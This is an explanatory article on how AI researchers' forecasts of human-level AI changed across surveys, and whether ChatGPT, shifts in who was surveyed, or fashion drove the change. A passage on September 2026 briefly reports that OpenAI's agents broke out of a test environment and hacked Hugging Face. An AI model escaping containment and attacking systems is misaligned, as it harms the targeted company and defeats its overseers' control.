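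| 44 years (2016, North America only) | 8.8 years | 2.4 years | 30 points |

The last row would require Asian graduates to replace North Americans in 30% of the sample, but North Americans made up only about 28% of the sample in 2016 and still made up 26% in 2023.

The same figures allow a full Kitagawa split for 2016 to 2023. Some of the waits below are estimates that treat the 50% dates as averages, so they could easily be off by a few years.

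| First degree | Share in 2016 | Wait in 2016 | Share in 2023 | Wait in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 33% | 30 years | 39% | 17 years |
| Elsewhere | 67% | 52 years | 61% | 28 years |
| Everyone | 100% | 45 years | 100% | 24 years |

The wait fell by 21 years. The changing mix of the two groups accounts for about 0.9 years of that, and changes within the groups account for the other 20. Both groups' waits fell by a little under half, so the gap between them also halved.

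The occupation forecasts provide another check. If a growing share of Asian graduates had caused the drop between 2022 and 2023, the same increase should explain every forecast that moved. Grace and colleagues measured each shift among people who answered in years. The next table shows those shifts divided by the 2016 gap between North American and Asian graduates.

| Forecast | Regional gap in 2016 | Shift earlier, 2022 to 2023 | Replacement needed |
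|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 44 years | 12.5 years | 28 points |
| Retail salesperson | 10 years | 3.5 years | 34 points |
| FAOL | 64 years | 37.5 years | 58 points |
| Surgeon | 10 years | 5.9 years | 62 points |
| AI researcher | 15 years | 21.8 years | 150 points |

No single change in the regional mix of respondents fits all five forecasts, and the change needed to fit the last one is impossible. This is only a rough check, because the 2016 gaps between regions come from small groups and may have changed by 2022. The truck driver forecast fits a change in the mix well enough, since the regions barely differed in 2016 and the forecast barely moved between 2022 and 2023.

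Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues also found a regional gap in 2019. They report that respondents with first degrees from Asia predicted a 49% shorter wait than those with first degrees from North America, though their regression coefficients give a figure of just under 40%. They warn that none of their regression results would remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons they made, and that the country of someone's first degree is an imperfect guide to where they come from.

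### Venues, experience and citations

The four publication venues added in 2023 barely changed the forecast date for HLMI. Grace and colleagues found that forecasts from researchers outside the two original venues differed from the rest by only three months. These researchers made up about 42% of the people who opened the survey, so adding them moved the overall date by a little over a month.

The two groups' forecasts differed most for full automation of labor (FAOL), by 6.3 years. By the same calculation, the new venues could account for about 2.6 of the 48 years by which that forecast moved. Forecasts for beating professional testers at all Atari games differed by 4.5 years, and those for telephone banking by 1.3. For the other 35 milestones compared, the two groups were within about seven months of each other.

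This is good evidence against one composition effect but weaker evidence about others, partly because the two sets of venues draw on overlapping communities. More than a quarter of the people from the original venues had also published at one of the new ones in the same year.

Experience is more relevant to whether newcomers brought new opinions. Grace and colleagues divided some of the 2023 respondents into quarters by time in the field and, as with citations, found no significant effect on HLMI forecasts. But each quarter had only 36 to 65 people. Judging by the spread of answers used to compare 2022 with 2023, the forecasts of two groups that size would have to differ by roughly twelve years for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

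Earlier surveys support this result. In 2016, neither citations nor years since starting a PhD predicted HLMI forecasts. In 2019, Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues found no significant effect of citations or years since a first degree among 289 respondents. They also found no significant effect of working in academia, but their estimate is compatible with academics expecting a wait from about 23% shorter to 54% longer than other researchers do. A difference near the upper end could matter if the balance between universities and companies changed a lot.

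Small groups can still rule out a very large difference, and newcomers would have needed to be very different to cause the drop by themselves. This is easiest to see with probabilities, for which the split is exact. The 2022 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, which suggests a chance of around 37% by 2047. The 2023 forecast gave 50% by 2047. Suppose that 28% of the 2023 sample were new to publishing, the figure if 90% of researchers keep publishing each year and the field grows by 25%. If everyone else still averaged 37%, the newcomers must have averaged

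(50 − 0.72 × 37) / 0.28 ≈ 83%

In that case, the least experienced quarter of respondents would have put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at more than twice their colleagues' estimate. Even 65 answers should reveal a gap that large. If half the sample were new, the newcomers would still have needed to put the chance at 63% on average.

At least half of the 2023 respondents had spent five years or more in their main area of AI, so they were working in the field before the 2022 survey, even if they weren't on its list. Since their forecasts didn't differ clearly from those of newer researchers, the simplest explanation is that many of them had changed their minds.

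More experience is modestly associated with less concern about risk. In 2023, 57.8% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Grace and colleagues report that the share was 54.4% among those with at least five years in their field, 51.4% among those with at least ten and 48.0% among those with at least twenty, so it must have been a little over 60% among those with less than five.

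A 20-point rise in the share of these newer researchers would raise the overall figure by only about 1.5 points. It also wouldn't explain why fewer people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance in 2023 than in 2022, since an influx of newcomers should have made the sample slightly more worried.

### Going back to the same people

In 2019, Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues recontacted all 352 people who had responded to the 2016 survey, which they believed was the first follow-up of a group of AI forecasters. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to usable answers from 2016. These 49 people saw the same definition of HLMI and the same answer format as in 2016, so differences in who was surveyed or how the question was worded cannot explain a change in their forecasts.

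| Group | Definition | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All 2016 respondents | Every task | 2058 |
| The 49, in 2016 | Every task | 2062 |
| The same 49, in 2019 | Every task | 2076 |
| Newly contacted researchers, in 2019 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |

(The first date differs from the usual 2061 because Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues combined the curves by a different method.)

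The forecasts of the 49 shifted later by 14 years, whereas ESPAI forecasts shifted earlier a few years afterwards. The change among the 49 wasn't statistically significant. When the researchers analysed the two answer formats separately, they found a significant change among people who filled in probabilities (p = 0.03) and practically none among those who filled in years (p = 0.86). A real change of mind should show up in both formats, so the result looks fragile.

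If the shift was real, the average stayed flat between 2016 and 2019 because established researchers moved to later dates while new ones gave earlier dates. The last row of the table seems to support this, since the newly contacted researchers gave a date 16 years earlier than the 49 did.

However, the newly contacted researchers were given the easier definition, which also compared machines only with the median person paid to do each task. The difference in wording could explain all 16 years. AI Impacts cites the rewording as one reason much of the 2019 data is hard to compare with its own data.

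The 49 people who replied again were also an unusual group. Only 14% of them had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply again and about 11 points less than the share among all the original respondents. If people who studied in Asia give dates 22 to 44 years earlier than others, that 11-point difference would make a sample's date 2.5 to 5 years later. In 2016, the 49 did give a date four years later than the full sample.

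This composition effect within the panel makes the 49 a poor guide to how everyone else changed their forecasts, though it can't explain why the 49 changed their own.

In the study, 41 returning respondents also answered questions about individual tasks. Among those who answered in years, forecasts were longer in 2019 than in 2016 (p = 0.041). But the question had changed from when a task would be feasible to when somebody would achieve it and make it public. The new wording should produce later dates even from people who haven't changed their minds.

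### LEAP's matched comparison

LEAP has more respondents and covers a more recent period. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's effect on society by 2040, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

The average rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, and none of this comes from new panellists, because the same people answered. The experts' average would rise by 0.20 if one in five of them moved up a full level and the rest stayed where they were.

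The average doesn't show the movement in both directions. While 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. If those percentages apply to the 264, about 40 people raised their forecasts by that much and about 29 lowered them by that much. Some of them had presumably changed their minds, and others may have answered a little carelessly the first or second time.

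There are signs that the upward shift is more than noise. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" as the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved up a level, from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The public's answers to the same question rose by only 0.07 points.

So experts do change their minds within a year, and the net effect can be noticeable even when most of them hardly change their views. But LEAP can't show what happened between 2022 and 2023, because it began two years later and this question isn't about when HLMI will arrive.

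Panels also have a composition problem. The panel had about 400 experts and superforecasters when the institute published its first results, so roughly a third are missing from the matched comparison. Those who remain answer questions about AI every month, which may lead them to follow the subject more closely than their colleagues do.

### What the tests could miss

Measured changes in who was surveyed explain little of the thirteen-year shift in forecasts between 2022 and 2023. The new venues account for about a tenth of a year. Region probably accounts for less than a year, unless the share of Asian graduates rose much faster in those fourteen months than over the previous six years. The most plausible explanation for the remainder is that people changed their minds, but the remainder also includes the effect of any changes in the sample that the tests missed.

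A survey of last year's authors can compare newcomers with people who stayed, but it misses those who stopped publishing. If the researchers who left after 2021 were unusually sceptical, the average predicted date would move earlier without anyone changing their mind.

The researchers who left would have to have been extremely sceptical to explain the whole shift. If 30% of the population sampled in 2022 had left, and the rest already gave HLMI an average 50% chance of arriving by 2047, those who left must have given it about 7% on average to bring the 2022 figure down to 37%. Some departures probably had the opposite effect. Researchers who join a frontier company and stop publishing may well expect HLMI sooner than those who stay at universities, so losing them would make the average date later. In that case, more people must have changed their minds than the published shift suggests.

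Researchers who expected HLMI early may also have become more likely to reply. ChatGPT's release could have had that effect on those it impressed. Suppose that half the field gave HLMI by 2047 an average chance of 10%, the other half gave it 65%, and both halves were equally likely to reply in 2022. If nobody changed their mind, the second half would have had to become about 2.7 times as likely to reply as the first to produce the 2023 result. Grace and colleagues found much smaller differences in response rates between industry researchers and others, and between women and men. A smaller change in who replied could still account for a few years of the thirteen-year shift.

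Dropout seems to matter less here than it did for the risk questions. In each round, 62% of respondents gave HLMI forecasts, even though far more people quit the survey before the end in 2022.

The tests also don't cover every trait that might matter, such as whether someone works on language models. Suppose researchers who work on them expect HLMI 15 years earlier than other researchers, and their share of the sample rose by 20 percentage points. The average forecast would move three years earlier, and comparing respondents by region, venue or citations might not show why.

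A researcher's topic, unlike where they took their first degree, can change along with their views. Someone might switch from robotics to language models because they have become convinced that language models are the future. A Kitagawa split by research topic would count that switch as a change in the mix of researchers, even though the person had changed their mind.

Over the longer period since 2016, the arrival of new researchers is harder to dismiss as a cause of the change. The 2016 survey team contacted 1,634 authors from the two original conferences. By 2023, those conferences had around 10,700 reachable authors, so the 1,634 would have made up only about 15% of them even if all were still publishing there. Most of the people whose forecasts produced the 2023 date therefore had no 2016 forecast on record, and some were still at school then.

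It makes little sense to ask whether those people changed their minds after 2016, so the question applies only to researchers who were already in the field. If these veterans had kept to the 2061 date forecast in 2016, they would have forecast a wait of 38 years in 2023, when the whole sample forecast 24. The most experienced quarter of respondents showed no significant difference from the rest, which suggests that they had changed their forecasts too. But that group had only 59 people, so its forecast could plausibly be ten years later than the average. That would be a wait of 34 years, which would mean that the veterans had hardly changed their forecasts.

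## Did ChatGPT and other public events move expert opinion?

People usually attribute the thirteen-year drop to ChatGPT. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, takes the drop as proof that AI experts were "just as surprised as everyone else" by the success of language models. If many researchers did change their minds between the two surveys, ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, but a lot else happened in those fourteen months.

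| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June to 3 August 2022 | AI Impacts runs the 2022 survey |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a much more capable model |
| 22 March 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems |
| 30 May 2023 | Leading researchers and executives sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
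| 5 to 24 October 2023 | AI Impacts runs the 2023 survey |

Grace and colleagues mention ChatGPT, the two public letters and the first moves towards regulation, but they don't attribute the drop to any of them. The difference between the two surveys combines the effects of ChatGPT, GPT-4, the letters and a year of ordinary research. ChatGPT could account for all thirteen years of the drop, for only three, or for sixteen if something else pushed the date three years later. There was also no comparison group, because by October 2023 it would have been hard to find AI researchers who hadn't heard of ChatGPT.

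Monthly surveys would have made it easier to tell which events changed experts' views, though even they could not have separated the effect of GPT-4 from that of the pause letter, which came eight days later. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wanted the next round to ask respondents what had changed their minds. People aren't always good at explaining their own opinions, but their answers would have been better than a guess based on the timing of events.

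If language models caused the drop, forecasts for tasks involving words and code should have moved more than forecasts for games and robots, and they mostly did. Grace and colleagues ranked the milestones by how much earlier experts expected them in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 one. Writing a best-seller, translating a newly discovered language, winning a university mathematics competition and writing simple Python code were near the top of those that moved earlier, while StarCraft, Lego and laundry were near the bottom.

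The fit isn't perfect. A robot winning a five-kilometre race was in the upper half, and a good high-school history essay, which ChatGPT could plainly help with, was in the lower half. The pattern also can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4 or other language models of the time, though it is harder to see why an open letter would have moved the date for Python code more than the date for laundry.

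### Forecasts between the surveys

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events and receive scores for accuracy. They can change their forecasts on any day, so the site can show when their opinion moved. However, Roser (2023) points out in *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* that these forecasters are not experts in AI. Their forecasts show when one group of attentive people changed its mind, but AI researchers may have changed theirs at a different time.

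The site has two long-running questions about AGI. The weaker one is when a single system will be able to pass a Turing test (convince a judge in conversation that it is human), do well on a college entrance exam and play a difficult video game, among other things. According to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, the stronger one requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car and average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions. Both standards are well below HLMI.

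| When | Date for weaker AGI | Date for stronger AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| August 2020 | – | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2040s | 2047 |
| Mid-April 2022 | 2033 | 2036 |
| July 2022 | March 2029 | 2036 |
| September 2022 | – | 2043 |
| November 2022, before ChatGPT | – | 2040 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | – |
| 24 March 2023 | about 2025 | about 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
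| Late 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The weaker date fell most in the spring of 2022, more than half a year before ChatGPT. In *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander reported that it had "plummeted" from the 2040s to 2033 within a week. He noted that the fall coincided with three advances: DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from descriptions; the language model PaLM; and Chinchilla, which suggested that developers had been training their models inefficiently. *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) reported that the date had reached January 2029 by June. Nine days after ChatGPT's release, it was October 2027, only 17 months earlier than it had been at the start of July.

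The change is less lopsided when measured by the expected wait for weaker AGI. That wait fell by about two-thirds in the spring of 2022, by about a quarter between July and December, and by roughly half between December and March 2023. The last drop came after the release of ChatGPT, during a period that included the release of GPT-4.

Metaculus's question about AGI, as opposed to weak AGI, gives more support to the claim that ChatGPT moved forecasts. Roser recorded a forecast of 2040 in November 2022. Four months later, ten days after GPT-4 came out, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) put the wait at about ten years, or around 2033. But the forecast had already risen from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September, with no equally famous event to explain the change, so some of the later fall may be noise too.

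Commenters on Leong's post could see a graph of the stronger forecast, and none of them placed the turning point at ChatGPT's release. One placed it in December 2021 and was puzzled, because the models that might have explained it didn't start coming out until February 2022. Another saw a steep drop in early 2022 and little clear movement afterwards, but thought the data were too noisy to identify the month.

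Secondhand accounts of the series need checking too. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, written soon after GPT-4's release, says the stronger date fell from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. But people who recorded the date in April 2022 gave it as 2036, down from about 2042, so the fall over that year was probably between five and eleven years, not 25.

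### New forecasters or changed minds?

Metaculus has the same composition problem as the surveys. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) recorded a drop in the predicted date for AGI from 2042 to 2036. Basil Halperin asked in the comments whether existing forecasters had changed their dates or new forecasters had arrived with earlier ones. He found that the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month.

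That growth could have been enough. If each forecast were a single date, and all 70 newcomers chose dates before 2036 while nobody else changed theirs, the median would be roughly the 177th earliest of the 354 dates. Those 177 dates would include the newcomers' 70 and the earliest 107 from the original 284 forecasters. The median would therefore move from the middle of the original group's dates to about 38% of the way up from the earliest. Opinions on AGI are so spread out that this could easily be a difference of six years.

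Alexander also thought the new models were no more impressive than several earlier ones, and wondered whether members of an insular group were persuading one another. Many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus read Less Wrong, an online forum where AI risk is a major topic. Early that April, the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had posted a despairing essay there about humanity's chances of surviving AI. The fall in the forecast may partly reflect that community's mood.

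AI Impacts began its 2022 survey in June, two months after the Metaculus forecasts fell. The researchers' forecast had moved by only a year since the 2016 survey, which suggests that they did not react to the same models as quickly as the Metaculus forecasters did.

At least one specialist had changed her forecast by then. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, had estimated a 50% chance that transformative AI would be possible and affordable by 2050. Roser, writing just before ChatGPT came out, reports that she had since moved that date to 2040. So perhaps people who followed AI forecasting closely reacted to the models of early 2022, while many ordinary researchers reacted only when they could use ChatGPT or GPT-4 themselves. This would fit all the dates, but nobody has tested it.

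### Two awkward facts for the ChatGPT story

Earlier breakthroughs seem to have had little effect on forecasts, which makes it harder to argue that ChatGPT moved them. OpenAI introduced GPT-3, the model family from which ChatGPT descends, in mid-2020, and specialists were very impressed. Yet the forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. If impressive language models lead experts to forecast earlier dates, GPT-3 should have done so too.

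Public events may have moved expert opinion for a while between those two surveys. The forecast date on the weaker Metaculus question was 2050 in early 2020, and Alexander recalls it being 2033 at some point that year, before it drifted back to the 2040s. This is weak evidence, because the early figure came from only about 20 forecasters.

On Metaculus, at least, the old dates didn't return after the 2023 drop, which could have been equally short-lived if researchers had been briefly caught up in the excitement. The forecast for the stronger question was April 2033 in February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's copy, about where it had been just after GPT-4 came out. By late 2026 it was April 2030, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

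The other difficulty is that researchers became less worried on average, though by an uncertain amount, as their predicted dates moved earlier. General alarm should have made them more worried. The two letters were about danger, so if they had persuaded many researchers, one would expect risk estimates to have risen.

Mowshowitz suggests that researchers were giving more moderate answers in general, perhaps because new people had entered the field and the subject had gone mainstream. The arrival of new people is a poor explanation, since less experienced respondents were slightly more worried. Alternatively, using ChatGPT may have moved the two forecasts in opposite directions, because it was more capable than many had expected but also mostly did what people asked.

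Language models probably caused much of the 2023 drop. The dates fit, the tasks whose forecasts moved most are broadly the ones that language models would be expected to affect, and no other explanation fits as well. The evidence that ChatGPT in particular caused the drop is much weaker. GPT-4 came out between the same two surveys, and some people had already changed their forecasts because of models that the public had barely heard of.

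### Hinton and Bengio

Two of the most famous AI researchers publicly changed their views in the same period. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 and told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, signed the pause letter and the extinction statement, and shortened his estimate for human-level AI from decades or longer to 5 to 20 years.

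These are clear cases of conversion, which the surveys can't provide, because each man described both his old view and his new one. But they are only two people, and news outlets report changed views far more than unchanged ones. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, continued to dismiss fears of extinction. Hinton and Bengio may also have helped cause the survey shift, since many respondents would have heard about their change of mind before October.

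Both Hinton's beliefs and his freedom to express them had changed. He said he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Someone who followed only his public statements could not have told how much each change contributed to what he said.

### September 2026

That problem is much larger for the warnings of September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he said people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also said senior people softened their language with the press.

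Coxon's colleagues and former colleagues quickly agreed. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was right and that the company didn't yet have a plan. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Anna Wang, also of Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI declined to give a probability for extinction but called the pace of progress "frankly terrifying".

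The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story from 29 September, describes later warnings that the nonprofit Palisade Research collected on video from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In one, Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more.

A rise in public warnings doesn't necessarily mean that experts have become more afraid, because the number of warnings also depends on what share of worried experts speak out. Suppose that 400 researchers at a company privately think the risk is at least 10%. If the share of them who speak out rises from 1% to 10%, the public hears from 40 people instead of four, even though nobody has changed their mind.

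Much of what these people said suggests that experts had become more willing to speak publicly about the risks. Coxon and Wang were describing what colleagues already believed, and Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said that preventing such a catastrophe had been his day job. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that it was up to him and the rest of the field "to be direct". A risk of 10% was already a common estimate. In the 2023 survey, where researchers didn't have to attach their names to their answers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than theirs because it is for the next ten years.

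The change also began before Coxon resigned. John Schulman wrote that he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July because the statement would help establish "common knowledge". It is easier to voice a worry after learning that a thousand colleagues share it. Fortune (2026) called the statement "notably careful and slightly vague". Hubinger's post six weeks later was blunter and more specific.

Some people's beliefs also seem to have changed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Irving said the risk was rising quickly. They had new evidence to consider, because in July OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Stephanie Chan, who signed the July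 statement, wrote that the speed of progress had kept surprising her however often she updated her predictions.

The replies to one viral post also don't show what the typical researcher thinks. Employees who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to post, and perhaps some reason not to. An anonymous survey of the same people before and after September would help separate belief from willingness to speak, but none of the available surveys did this. The matched LEAP forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute end in May 2026 and concern AI's effect on society, not extinction.

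The survey Sandle reported in November also lacks a matching survey from just before September, so any rise in support for a slowdown since the 2023 ESPAI could have happened at any time in those three years.

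## Has expert opinion followed the evidence or the fashion?

Language models probably caused much of the shift to earlier forecast dates in 2023, but that doesn't show that the shift was reasonable. A researcher who tried GPT-4, worked out what it implied and adjusted their forecast accordingly would give the same survey answers as one who made the same adjustment because everybody at a conference was talking about GPT-4.

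Over a series of forecasts, though, the two explanations lead to different expectations.

| Test | If experts follow the evidence | If experts follow fashion |
|---|---|---|
| Were past forecasts accurate? | Errors go in both directions and are fairly small | Experts do no better than outsiders |
| Were revisions predictable? | Nobody can tell which way the next one will go | Dates keep moving one way while a mood lasts, then swing back |
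| Were revisions in proportion to the news? | Large changes follow important results | Large changes follow publicity |
| Did related answers move together? | Forecasts that depend on each other shift together | The much-discussed forecast moves and the others stay behind |

Evidence and fashion can each explain part of the change in expert opinion. New evidence and publicity usually arrive together, and a researcher who copies a well-informed colleague makes a better forecast, even though copying is a poor reason to change it.

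### Forecasts that have come due

Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues complained that the field had too few resolved forecasts to judge anyone's calibration. Some forecasts from the first ESPAI round can now be checked. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* lists 32 tasks, and respondents expected AI to be able to do 20 of them within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. The table covers six tasks with fairly clear outcomes.

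| Condition in the 2016 survey | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat top professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 2022 | Robots were still much slower than people in 2022 |
| Write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort" | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 |
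| "Physically assemble any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions", with non-specialised hardware | 2024 | No robot could do this in 2024 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would "receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors" | 2026 | GPT-4 could do this in 2023 |
| "Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition" | 2050 | In November 2025, a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human scored 90 |

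If a group is well calibrated, about half of the events it forecasts should happen before its 50% dates. Four of these six did, which is consistent with good calibration, but the six tasks were chosen for their clear outcomes and are not a random sample.

Researchers' forecasts were about three years too late for code and essays, too early for robots, and 24 years too late for the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. They expected a machine to fold shirts 28 years before one could match the best maths students, but the maths seems to have come first. They judged the average pace of progress tolerably well but were poor at predicting which tasks would be hard.

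Individual researchers disagreed much more than the averages suggest. In tables that Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues compiled from the 2016 answers, 26 people estimated when machine translation would have an even chance of reaching human level. Their answers ranged from 2 to 40 years, with a median of 7. For the LEGO task, 13 people gave answers from 0 to 60 years. With answers this far apart, most of them must have been badly wrong whatever happened, even where the average was close.

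Some of the surveys' early dates for human-level AI have also passed. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey, which used an easier definition, gave it a 10% chance by 2022, and the 2016 ESPAI forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025. Neither event happened, but this is only weak evidence against the forecasts, since each gave a 90% chance that it wouldn't happen by then.

### The unsolved problem in mathematics

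The 2023 survey contained a harder mathematical task. AI Impacts asked when an AI system, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, could "solve one without more input from humans". The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

Grace and colleagues report that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel within ten years. They expected it to do the mathematics 20 years later, around 2050, after high-level machine intelligence had been achieved.

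It took three years. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and one of the seven problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematics, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps the next day.

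However, this proof doesn't quite meet the survey's condition, because Alpöge worked on it with the AI model Claude and contributed a good deal himself. In the announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes choosing which two ideas to combine and guiding the work to the right setting. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", but this became clear only after he had made those contributions.

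An earlier result fits the condition better. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven, by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes 10,000 autonomous agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The company had set them to work on every open Millennium problem at once, which is close to handing over a list, and they reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started.

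This case is disputed too. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year on related problems using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI said that its researchers and agents never saw the pair's unpublished work, but couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. If so, some human input may have reached the agents through training. The survey's wording seems to refer to help given after the system receives the list, and on that reading the agents passed.

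How bad a miss is this? A 50% date of 2050 leaves some chance of an early arrival. On the simplest curve, where the chance that something hasn't happened halves every 27 years, the chance of success within three years is

1 − 2^(−3/27) ≈ 7%

Researchers have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics by decades. One event that had been given a 7% chance, among 39 tasks, would not discredit the 2016 respondents. But their forecast for the Putnam was also far too late, and they did not expect AI to prove publishable theorems routinely and autonomously until about 2060.

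Just before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035, and as recently as July they had expected it in the 2040s. Mowshowitz points out that many of them don't update their forecasts continuously, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than those numbers suggest, though nowhere near 2026. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown on the list of problems given to the agents: "We didn't expect it to solve any."

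### Forecasts over shorter periods

Shorter-term forecasts can be checked sooner, and their errors are harder to excuse. In late 2025, the LEAP panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December.

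The jump is less dramatic than it sounds. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. The best four models before GPT-5.2 had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. Still, the jump took only weeks, while the experts had five years of progress in mind.

The panel's forecasts of task length followed the same pattern. Within three weeks of the question opening in April 2026, a new model had achieved most of the progress that experts expected for the whole year. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. By May, the new model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, only 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. Even at one doubling a year, AI would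 reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027.

Forecasters had made similar errors before. The Forecasting Research Institute checked the near-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament and found that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

A different group, the 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, made better forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed their forecasts. Most respondents had found the survey through AI Digest's posts and newsletter. The group was mostly junior and expected very fast progress, and half predicted high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2030 or earlier.

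| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

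Two of the forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high, so they show no strong bias in either direction. The FrontierMath result slightly overstates the forecasters' skill, because OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score to 24%, while the survey was open. Figures in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* imply that about two-thirds of the participants answered after the announcement.

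The forecasters were less accurate about revenue and public opinion than about technical progress. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. People who follow AI closely may overestimate how much other people think about it.

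Epoch AI found that participants who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later, with the later group slightly ahead. This result doesn't suggest that people with early HLMI dates understand AI better. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think HLMI is decades away, because AI that scores well may still be unable to do real jobs. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts is therefore weak evidence that a person's HLMI date is right.

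### Why good revisions are unpredictable

Suppose that a forecaster gives HLMI a 30% chance by 2040, and that an important experiment will finish next year. She thinks success and failure are equally likely. After a success she would say 50%, and after a failure 10%. Her average forecast next year is

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%

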